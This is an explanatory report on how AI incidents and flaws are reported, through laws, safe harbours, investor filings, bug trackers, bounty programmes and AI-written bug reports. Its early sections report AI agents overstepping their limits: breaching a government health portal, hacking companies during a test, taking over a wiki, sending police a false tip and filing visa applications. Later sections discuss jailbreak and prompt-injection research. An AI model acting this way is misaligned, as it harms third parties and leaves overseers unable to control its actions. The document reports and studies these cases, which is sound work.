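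People also disagree about how independent the outside investigation was. OpenAI let in researchers from two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, who published a report in late August. Fischer and Presta count this among the signs that AI companies are governing themselves better. Mission Local stresses that OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the think tank Encode AI, said the researchers did a good job but hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures.

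The report can be reliable about those 18 days and still leave out what matters most to a court. The agreed period begins after the irregular activity in May, so the investigation couldn't establish what OpenAI knew then or whether it should have stopped the tests. A company worried about liability would have good reason to set these limits, though OpenAI may have had other reasons.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. Arnold and Llerena observe that under a voluntary system, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A company that has already disclosed a failure therefore benefits from a law that makes its competitors do the same, which may explain OpenAI's request.

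### Late discoveries

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on unintended actions its models had taken in testing and internal use. One model had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model submitted the tip in July and that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months. Another model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Anthropic contacted the department on 8 October. The department had not processed any of the applications.

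A 15-day deadline like California's would have made little difference in Philadelphia, even if the incident had qualified. The deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, and Anthropic told the police soon after that. Almost all of the delay came earlier, when the evidence was in records but nobody had yet recognised it as a problem. A reporting law therefore relies on companies monitoring well enough to notice incidents.

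Other delays came after the company knew about the failure. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and only did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A deadline could help in such cases if the law covers them, but Fischer and Presta say no such breakout has clearly met the state laws' threshold so far.

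In several of these cases, somebody outside the company already had the evidence. Hugging Face had its own account of the breach, a newspaper had the Gemini story, and outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki. Once outsiders know, silence protects a company much less, and publishing its own account at least lets it explain itself. Anthropic's disclosure looks like better evidence of candour, because the company found the incidents itself. Companies also publish reports about malicious users, but the main wrongdoer in those is somebody else.

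Within hours of Anthropic's disclosure, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI, said that companies "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the statement didn't make clear how the government would enforce the demand or penalise a company that ignored it. A month earlier, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported that the administration's framework for advanced models contained no process for companies to report incidents publicly before a model's release.

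In mid-October the task force put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. Hoefer explains that the practices cover near misses as well as incidents, and include keeping tamper-resistant logs and looking for root causes. So as of December 2026, the federal government has made a demand with no stated penalty and issued guidance that companies may ignore. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

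Two bills pending in the House of Representatives would go further. H.R. 9333 follows McGregor's preference for a voluntary start. It would have NIST, the US standards agency, set up a voluntary programme and a national database for AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. Three representatives introduced it on 18 June 2026, and it went to that committee. H.R. 9477 would instead require developers of highly capable models to report certain incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days, with penalties of up to $2 million per violation, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *AI Incident Reporting Act*. In return, the reports would stay confidential.

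### Immunity in exchange for candour

Aviation faced a similar problem in the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but there was no good way to pass the warning on to TWA's.

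The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had a reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 the reports have gone to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs through the wrong altitude, but nobody is hurt and perhaps nobody else notices. The pilot reports the mistake to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is confidential but not anonymous, because an analyst may phone the pilot for details. NASA then removes names and other identifying information from the report, and returns the part of the form with the pilot's name on it as proof that the pilot filed it.

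FAA rules forbid the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, such as from radar, it can still record a violation, but it will usually waive the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot has had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or incompetence. This narrow immunity protects individuals from the regulator, but it doesn't prevent an injured passenger from suing an airline.

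The design makes the most sense for near misses. Investigators look into a crash whether or not the pilot wants to talk, but information about a near miss may be lost if the pilot keeps quiet.

In their review of nine safety-critical industries, Wei and Heim ask when it is appropriate to collect near misses, protect reporters' identities and send reports to a regulator, rather than recommending one design for all purposes. Few systems serve both learning and accountability, so the answers should depend on the purpose. There is good reason for a system meant for learning to accept near misses, hide names and keep reports away from the people who impose fines. A system meant to hold companies responsible needs the names and a recipient with the power to act. Under the AI laws in force, confidential reports go to public authorities, but mostly only after somebody has been harmed, so the authorities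 miss much of the kind of information that aviation gets from near misses.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, proposes combining requirements with incentives. Mandatory reporting would extend to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would cover cases like Hugging Face. Sufficiently serious events would be investigated independently. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions, rules on which data developers must preserve, and plans for fixing failures, with follow-up and lessons for the rest of the industry. To encourage early and candid reports, it recommends piloting *safe harbours*, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it meets set conditions.

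A safe harbour could also shield negligence. Suppose the chatbot's supplier has known for months that the bot invents returns periods but has done nothing, then files a full report the day before Dana sues. Complete immunity would reward it for the delay. This is hard to avoid because, as Hoefer describes, a report that helps engineers prevent the next failure may also be the best evidence of what the company knew and when.

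Aviation's conditions offer a partial answer. A short deadline would exclude the supplier's late confession, and the requirement that the mistake be inadvertent would probably exclude the months of inaction. But these conditions fit companies less well than pilots, because a pilot can misread an altitude in a second, while a company that ships a chatbot without testing it has usually decided to do so, often with several people involved.

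A more promising compromise is to protect the report and leave the underlying evidence open to the courts. Dana's lawyer couldn't use the supplier's report but could still demand the logs and internal emails. GovAI's rules on preserving data would help by stopping a company from reporting candidly and then deleting the proof. Arnold and Llerena suggest another way to lower the risk: letting companies anonymise and combine reports. That would work for spotting trends, but it would remove details an investigator needs. Nobody has shown that AI companies would disclose more under either arrangement, so a pilot is a reasonable way to find out.

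### What companies tell investors

Securities law pushes companies toward disclosure, because they can face liability for misleading investors. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, must disclose *material* risks, those that a reasonable investor would consider important. Their filings therefore show which AI harms they think could cost them money.

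*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these filings with public incident databases. The study covered 9,001 incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, such as privacy violations or false information. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, the main model agreed closely with a human coder (Cohen's kappa of 0.92 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). For 1,901 incidents, suitable filings existed from both before and after the event.

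In 950 of those 1,901 cases (50%), the company did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or after the incident. In 845 (44.5%) it mentioned the risk both before and after, in 99 (5.2%) only after, and in the other seven only before.

The 50% includes incidents that companies didn't report but whose type of risk their filings already mentioned. When Google's Gemini told a student to die, for example, the incident counted as covered because Alphabet's filings already warned of that type of risk, even though the warning didn't describe the incident. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings. Another 23 led to a revised warning that named the technology, product or harm involved. These figures fit McGregor's account, but many incidents are too small to matter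 to investors, so a company could leave them out without hiding anything it had to disclose. For this reason, Allmendinger and colleagues treat the gaps as missing disclosure, not as violations of the law.

Companies' filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which include false outputs, unreliable behaviour and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the news. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings never mentioned. The gap also appears within single companies. Alphabet had warned of the type of risk involved in 66% of its system failures but in none of its harms to society.

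Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when somebody can hold them liable for it. People whose privacy a company violates can complain or sue, but people affected by a weaker press usually can't. Online fraud also fits this explanation, since companies never disclosed the risk type in 42% of fraud cases, and victims of a scam advertisement can rarely recover their money from the platform that showed it. Liability can lead a company to warn investors about a type of harm, but it can also discourage the company from recording a particular case.

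Companies that only deploy someone else's system, like Dana's shop, may be especially poor sources of information. They had disclosed the type of risk in advance in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that only provided the system. Deployers may be relying on general warnings about defective products, which can miss problems specific to AI.

Companies now disclose more of their AI risks, though the increase could partly reflect standard wording. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the company's filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on ordinary cybersecurity, where companies' warnings were associated with later breaches. That link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to add warnings regardless of their exposure. To test whether the AI filings were equally indiscriminate, Allmendinger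 and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. If the warnings had no connection to the kind of incident, companies would have disclosed 29% of the harms to society in advance. They disclosed 1%, so companies are choosing which risks to mention.

Some evidence from outside AI also suggests that publishing failures in financial filings can make those failures less common. Injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in these filings. However, those filings contained each mine's actual record, while most AI filings only warn about what might happen.

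The study has several limits. It relies on databases built from news coverage, which overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world. The result also depends on the choice of categories, since using seven broad types of risk instead of 24 lowers the share never disclosed from 50% to 42%. The comparison leaves out most of the record because 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, which is private, is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

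## How do bug trackers and flaw-reporting programmes decide that a fault is real?

A company may discuss a failure at length with the customers who found it, even if it leaves that failure out of its filings. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep public bug trackers on GitHub for their coding assistants, where anyone can report a fault, add evidence or dispute the diagnosis. GitHub calls each report an *issue*, a term unrelated to the AI Incident Database's category of the same name. Flaw-reporting programmes take other reports through private forms, and some pay the people who submit them. In both cases, the person judging the report can usually rerun the system.

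### One issue from filing to closure

On 2 April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip maker AMD, filed issue 42796 in Anthropic's tracker. Laurenzo wrote in the title that Claude Code had been "unusable for complex engineering tasks" since its February updates. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Laurenzo had analysed 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading a file or running a command) from 6,852 sessions. The issue had 293 comments within days.

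Most reports are much smaller and follow a template. OpenAI asks anyone with a complaint about Codex, its coding agent, to search the existing issues first and add a thumbs-up if the problem is already there. A new report must describe the problem, include the full error messages and prompts, and give the steps to reproduce it. OpenAI prefers text to screenshots and sends people who only need help to a separate discussion board.

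These rules mostly save the maintainers' time. Reporters want a fix, and perhaps credit for finding the fault, while maintainers want a small number of reports they can act on. The drawback of the duplicate rule is that it treats similar symptoms as having the same cause. The complaints about Claude Code turned out to have three causes. If a thousand users had given one issue a thumbs-up, Anthropic could have seen how many people were unhappy, but not which change had affected each of them.

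In the tracker for PyTorch, a software library for building AI models, the label "triaged" means that a team member has looked at the report and assigned it to a part of the software, not that anyone has confirmed the fault. One report with this label, *torch.fft.irfft(torch.fft.rrft) is not identity on MPS*, is easy to check. A mathematical transform followed by its inverse should give back the original signal, and it did on an ordinary processor but not on Apple's graphics hardware. A maintainer can run the same code on both and already has a good idea of where to look for the cause.

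OpenAI's *Codex Bug*, a set of instructions for an AI agent that helps with triage, gives the agent three options: check the claim against the sources, ask for more information, or explain why it is not a bug. If the report includes the conversation's ID, the agent can look up the logs. Users often can't post such details in public. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a representative asked people to email support because the company needed personal details such as the session ID. The diagnosis may then continue in private, so other readers never learn the result.

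In a public reply to Laurenzo, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, who posts as bcherny, praised the analysis but ruled out one suspected cause, a February change that hid the model's reasoning from users. The change affected only the display, bcherny wrote, and not how much the model reasoned. If so, anyone who judged the model's effort by the reasoning on the screen would have seen a drop that wasn't real. A journalist could have reported both positions, but only Anthropic could check them against the code.

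Anthropic took longer to diagnose the other problems. It had been investigating complaints since early March, but at first it couldn't tell them apart from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its staff's use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problems. Besides the bug that kept clearing the assistant's reasoning, which went live on 26 March, it eventually found two deliberate changes that had done harm. On 4 March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, and on 16 April it had told the model to keep its messages short. It found the effect of the instruction to keep messages short by removing lines from the model's standing instructions and retesting after each removal. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

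Engineers can find causes this way because they can change one thing and see whether the fault goes away. *Understanding the Nature of System-Related Issues in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Ren and Kästner, 2020) describes a simpler case. A user of Keras, another library for building models, reported that training which took one or two seconds in version 2.0.8 took more than ten in version 2.0.9. By comparing the two versions, the developers could see roughly where to look, and they traced the delay to a function that counted the model's parameters one by one. In a public tracker the user can also try the fix and object if it doesn't work, whereas a news story usually ends before anyone has tested an explanation.

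Issue 42796 is now closed, but Anthropic's three causes don't fully explain the decline it describes. Laurenzo dated the decline to February, and the earliest of the three changes came in March. Laurenzo's data may reflect some other change, or a difference in the team's work. Users can also describe a symptom well but be wrong about its source. The issue's title began with the tag "[MODEL]", as a link in the forum thread *Is Opus 4.6 broken?* shows, but Anthropic found all three faults in the software around the model.

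Some investigations find no main cause. After similar complaints about Codex, the Codex team reported no single large fault that would explain a steady decline (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). The team blamed a mixture of smaller faults and shifts in behaviour over time, some of them encouraged by new features.

### "Expected behaviour" and "cannot reproduce"

Maintainers close many issues without a fix, often because the product is doing what they meant it to do. In March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning after finding in tests that this made results slightly worse but waits much shorter. It explained the change to users inside the product. A maintainer could have closed any issue filed that week complaining that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, because the user was describing expected behaviour. A month later Anthropic reversed the change and called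 it "the wrong tradeoff".

"Expected behaviour" therefore describes what the developer intended, and users may still have lost work. In Dana's case, the chatbot's supplier could truthfully reply that language models sometimes get facts wrong and that it warns of this in its documentation, but Dana would still have lost $900.

"Cannot reproduce" means that an engineer failed to trigger a reported fault, which may still be real. For example, a bug that kept clearing Claude Code's reasoning appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it harder for Anthropic to find. One ran only on its internal servers, and the other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic needed more than a week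 to confirm the cause even with many complaints to work from, and an engineer with only one might have given up much sooner.

It is hard to say how often this happens. Ren and Kästner compared 121 issues from machine-learning libraries with 332 from ordinary software frameworks, and found that users of the machine-learning libraries wrote more detailed reports, which were not necessarily harder to reproduce. But they studied problems such as slowness, memory use and crashes, not wrong outputs. They also included only issues that ended in a fix, which would have excluded most reports that nobody could reproduce.

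### When the fault is a rate

With a language model, the fault may be that some share of its answers is bad. If the furniture shop's chatbot gets the returns period wrong in 2% of conversations, an engineer who asks Dana's question 20 times will miss the error about two times in three (0.98²⁰). But if 20,000 customers ask it, about 400 will get a wrong answer.

Checking a repair takes even more work. If the chatbot gives 20 good answers in a row after a change, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, because a chatbot with that error rate has about a 5% chance of doing so. To show that a change has halved the rate from 2% to 1%, the engineer would need about 2,300 runs of each version (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level), which few people will do for a single ticket.

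More runs don't help if they all lack the condition that triggers the fault. Claude Code's idle-session bug, for example, would not have appeared in any number of fresh sessions. A user who mentions returning to a session after lunch may help an engineer more than one who has counted the errors. Anthropic credited the diagnosis to people who had sent feedback from inside the product or posted specific, reproducible examples.

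In *Rethinking Issue Resolution for AI/ML Systems*, Adnan, Rahman and colleagues (2026) examined 100 closed issues from four open-source projects: TensorFlow and scikit-learn (libraries for building models), MLflow (which helps teams manage models) and AutoGPT (an AI agent). Developers visibly tried to reproduce the problem in 42 of the issues. In one TensorFlow issue, they struggled to tell whether a patch had improved a model's accuracy because repeated runs gave inconsistent results. Randomness made the fix hard to check in four issues. Developers used statistical tests in three of these and repeated runs with different random seeds in the fourth.

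Four in a hundred is a small share, but most of the sample comes from tools for building and managing models, where many faults are in ordinary code. The share is probably higher for chatbots. The sample also excludes issues that were still open, which may include the hardest ones.

Of the 64 issues that concerned AI components, 28 needed changes outside the code, such as to settings, library versions, training data or prompts. AutoGPT's developers solved one problem by rewriting the prompts and the background information they sent to the model. Someone who checks only a product's code to see whether its maintainers acted on a complaint can therefore miss the repair.

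### Private forms

People who find a flaw that an attacker could use are normally supposed to report it privately so the developer can fix it first. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases for their work on FLARE-AI, a form that can send one report to several recipients. The existing forms ranged from 7 fields, in OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, to 53, in the form from MITRE ATLAS, a project that records attacks on AI systems.

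People who report flaws want short forms, but the developers who receive the reports want detail. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they would like a session ID, as well as the version and access details that most forms don't ask for. Researchers replied that outsiders can't answer some questions, such as whether the training data caused the fault.

Even a long form can omit important questions. Recipients said they need to know whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, because that affects how urgently they must act. This question appears in only two of the 12 systems, Google's and the one run by the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies handle vulnerabilities that affect several of them.

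Only three of the 12 forms accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's on the bounty platform HackerOne, CERT's, and the AI Incident Database's. Anonymity protects people who fear retaliation, such as employees, but it also means nobody can ask them for a missing version number. A developer who can't reproduce the flaw from the form alone may have to drop the report.

The forms also differ in what they accept. Anthropic's HackerOne form, Google's form and OpenAI's Bugcrowd form all take vulnerabilities, but OpenAI has a separate form for harmful content, and Google sends complaints about content to other channels. A researcher who gets a chatbot to write something dangerous may not know which form to use, and many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's forms existed. AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are especially hard to report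 because keeping or sending the evidence can itself be a crime, and few of the forms explain what to do instead.

The survey is good evidence of what the forms asked when Longpre and colleagues examined them between July 2025 and January 2026. It doesn't show which design works best, because nobody has measured whether longer forms lead to faster repairs or how many people they discourage from reporting.

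### What bounties pay for

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found no reporting channel at 36% of them. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, and most of the rest accepted reports without paying. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often those policies explicitly included or excluded some common types of flaw.

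| Type of problem | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user shouldn't see | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 |

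The numbers are small, but the pattern is clear. Companies accept flaws that expose data or their own intellectual property, and they often refuse those that consist only of what the model says. Dana's wrong answer would count as a hallucination, so most of the policies that mention the subject would exclude it even if it appeared every time. (The furniture shop itself would not be in the study, because Piao and colleagues left out companies that merely install a chatbot.)

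The companies gave several reasons. Eight said such reports show too little impact on security, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five said the results can't be reproduced reliably, and two said they can't patch the problem. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that it may be impossible to prevent jailbreaks completely.

These are reasonable grounds for not paying. A company that offers a bounty needs to be able to confirm the fault and act on it. If Google paid for every jailbreak, people could keep rewording the same trick and resubmitting it. But Google's point about sessions covers only harm to other users of the product. If a fraudster jailbreaks a chatbot to write convincing letters to pensioners, nobody else's session is affected, and the victims may never have used the chatbot.

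Piao and colleagues also matched 320 entries in the AI Incident Database to 47 of the companies. Most of the incidents involved harmful or false content, but the companies' policies, like academic research, focused on technical vulnerabilities. A company can therefore receive few valid bounty reports about a chatbot that regularly misleads people. Some companies make exceptions. One policy accepts reports of bad outputs that change a victim's account or data, and Google has a dedicated channel for abuse reports.

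Of the 33 bounty programmes that published rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for ordinary software flaws. Nine paid more than they did for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than its highest reward for an ordinary one.

### Why reviewers reject reports

The best data on rejections come from ordinary software. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,942 published reports from HackerOne, of which reviewers had rejected 1,400 (14%). The rejection rate for all reports could be quite different, because companies and reporters choose which ones to publish.

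Programmes can reject reports that are true. Zheng and colleagues sorted the reasons for rejecting reports of information leaks, a common kind of flaw. Some reports were spam or impossible to reproduce. Others were accurate but described a low risk, a deliberate design choice, a problem in another company's software or something an earlier reporter had already found. In one case, a website did reveal where its files were stored, but the bounty didn't cover that site. The reviewer closed the report as "Informative", a status for useful information that requires no security action. Counting only accepted reports therefore underestimates how many are true.

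HackerOne also scores its reporters. They gain 7 points of reputation when a company resolves the flaw they reported, and lose 5 for a report that doesn't apply and 10 for spam. This discourages careless reports, but it can also discourage people from reporting a worrying result they saw once and can't reproduce, and such results may be common with AI systems.

Zheng and colleagues suspect that reputation also influences the reviewers. They found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 155 pairs (60%) and the worse one in 66 (25%). In the rest, the two had equal reputations. In one pair, both people reported that an attacker could trick visitors into clicking on hidden parts of a website. The reporter with 8,342 reputation points saw the flaw fixed, while the report from the one with 44 was closed as Informative.

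This is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears. The two reports in that example went to different organisations, and the reviewer who rejected the second explained that a hijacked click on that site couldn't change anything sensitive. The reputation scores came from the reporters' public profiles, so they probably include points earned from the accepted reports themselves. Experienced reporters may also attach better evidence, such as videos, which the comparison of texts couldn't account for.

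There is better evidence that the written rules don't fully explain reviewers' decisions. When Zheng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5 only the text of each report, it identified 28% of the invalid ones. For reports of information leaks, adding the company's list of covered websites and products raised the figure only from 29% to 33%. Adding similar past reports, with the reasons for any rejections, raised it to 86%. Reviewers apparently follow precedents that a newcomer can't learn from the list. They also cite a study by Ayala and colleagues, which found that open-source maintainers' decisions to accept a report depended more on its quality and a working demonstration than on formal criteria. Reviewers now have another reason to insist on demonstrations, because AI can write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist.

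### Protecting outside researchers

Unlike Dana, researchers who look for flaws on purpose risk losing their accounts. Testing whether a chatbot will help with fraud requires asking it to, which can break the company's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Researchers who need those accounts for other work may choose safer topics, delay publication or share their results only with close contacts. Much of this account comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, so it explains how fear of suspension can distort research but not how often it does.

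Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. This protects the person who finds the flaw, unlike the safe harbours that GovAI suggests for companies. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would agree not to suspend these researchers' accounts. US Justice Department guidelines already say that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but they don't stop a company from suing or closing an account. The guidelines' definition of this research also covers only security flaws, while Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues want to protect tests for other harmful behaviour too.

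Companies' terms of service are meant to deter misuse, and in the logs a researcher's request for a scam letter looks just like a fraudster's. If anyone could escape suspension by claiming to do research, fraudsters would claim it too. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that companies let universities or non-profit organisations vouch for researchers in advance, or at least give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Vouching would prevent more interruptions, since research stops while a company considers an appeal. But it could exclude capable people who don't belong to an institution, whereas anyone could appeal.

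Legal protection has since become fairly common among companies whose disclosure policies mention AI. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of those policies, compared with 18% of the others. Only about a fifth of the 264 companies have such a clause, because many have no policy or just an email address. A clause tied to a disclosure policy may also protect only the research that the policy allows. If a company excludes jailbreaks and false statements, a researcher who tests for them may get neither payment nor protection.

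## What happens to checking when AI writes the bug reports?

Until recently, filing a detailed report of a software flaw meant studying the code, triggering the fault and writing up the steps. A language model can now produce a similar-looking document in minutes, whether or not the flaw exists, while an expert may need hours to show that it doesn't. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) compares the result to the overgrazing of a shared pasture, because each reporter gains by sending one more report and the maintainers have to check it. "Slop" is the usual name for AI output that looks competent but has little substance. Almost all the evidence about AI-written reports comes from ordinary software.

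### The cost of refuting a report

The best-documented case is curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. In July 2025 its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that every security report occupied three or four people, for half an hour to three hours per person.

Suppose three people each spend an hour checking a report, so every report takes three hours of work, whether it is right or wrong. The checking time per real vulnerability is then three hours divided by the share of reports that turn out to be real vulnerabilities.

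| Share confirmed | When curl had roughly this share | Reports per confirmed vulnerability | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2024 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 5% | Before the bounty ended in January 2026 | 20 | 60 |
| 16% | April 2026 | 6.3 | 19 |

If four people needed three hours each, the figure at 5% would be 240 hours.

This calculation counts all other reports as wasted effort, which is too harsh. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of curl's security reports described an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability. If those count as useful too, the time spent in 2026 falls to about five hours per real fault.

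### From slop to "high volume, high quality"

Curl had paid for vulnerability reports through HackerOne since 2019. In May 2025 Stenberg began asking every reporter about AI use and banning anyone who sent slop, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The project had not yet received a valid report made with AI's help. The first came in August, from a Google team. In September a researcher used ZeroPath, an AI-powered code analyser, to compile a list of more than 200 possible problems, which led to about 50 fixes.

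Most people using AI were less careful. The share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5%. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that payments would stop on 31 January. The project moved its security reports to GitHub, soon decided this was a mistake, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

By April the share of reports that were confirmed had recovered to 15–16%, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In his update for one week that month, Stenberg counted seven new reports, one of which proved to be a vulnerability. By late May more than one report was arriving each day. In October Stenberg called the problem "high volume, high quality". Invented flaws had practically disappeared since the spring, even though every report of the previous few months had involved AI to some extent.

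It is hard to say how much of this recovery came from ending the payments, because AI models were improving at the same time. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend. These projects probably didn't all change their payments that winter, so better models likely explain a good part of the recovery.

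Google's experience suggests that offering payment still affects whether people check their reports. In March 2026, its bounty programme for open-source software was receiving reports with hallucinated details and began to demand stronger proof for some of them, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). On 1 October, it stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in Google's open-source products. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, attributes the pause to a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. The pause was to last until the end of the year, with an update due in the first quarter of 2027, according to BriefTea's *Google paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming AI reports*. These reporters also had access to better models, but someone hoping for a reward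 can still send a model's output without checking it.

Even careful AI reports can misjudge how serious a problem is. In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four. One of the rejected reports had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. Overall, 91% of the reports identified something that needed fixing, but only 11% identified a confirmed vulnerability. Part of that gap is due to curl's decision to set a higher bar for minor vulnerabilities.

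### A study of 101 projects

Curl is one unusually prominent project. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers 120,918 bug reports filed between January 2024 and September 2026 in 101 open-source projects. These were the Linux kernel and 100 projects drawn at random from popular GitHub repositories.

A language model read each report and the discussion below it, looking for evidence that AI had found the bug or helped a person find it. It also marked reports that maintainers suspected of being AI-generated. A second model repeated the task, and three human reviewers settled the disagreements. If both models made the same mistake, it could have gone uncorrected.

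The models found 3,000 reports that involved AI. Such reports rose from 0.7% of all reports in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. In most of them, a person had run into a problem and used AI to diagnose it, suggest a fix or write it up. In 396 of them, AI had discovered the bug, and nearly all of those were filed in 2026.

The true share is almost certainly higher, because the models could count AI use only if the reporter disclosed it or someone mentioned it. Some of the rise may come from people becoming more open about using AI. Undisclosed AI reports were in the comparison group, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

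Liu and colleagues measured *completeness* by checking for seven elements, including the affected component, the steps to reproduce the fault and the behaviour the user expected. They measured *validity* by whether maintainers confirmed the bug. About 51% of the AI-involved reports were highly complete, compared with 34% of the others. The gap shrank to 8.7 percentage points when they compared reports from the same project and quarter, but remained significant. Validity did not differ significantly between the two groups.

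Among AI-involved reports, the highly complete share grew by 5.4 percentage points a quarter and the valid share by 4.9. But the validity figure covers only reports on which maintainers reached a clear verdict, and the share without one grew from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. If maintainers settle the easiest cases first, the real improvement in validity could be smaller.

Maintainers were least likely to answer reports of bugs that AI discovered by itself, replying to fewer than a fifth of them within 30 days. Of the 160 reports that were closed within 90 days, 71 had neither a clear verdict nor any comments. Overloaded maintainers can save time by ignoring a report instead of refuting it, but they will also miss some real bugs.

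### Why a complete report can still be wrong

A model can fill in most of a bug template from a brief error description. It can infer what the software should have done and write plausible steps to reproduce the bug, even if nobody has tried them. These details don't show that the bug exists, which depends on what happens when the code runs.

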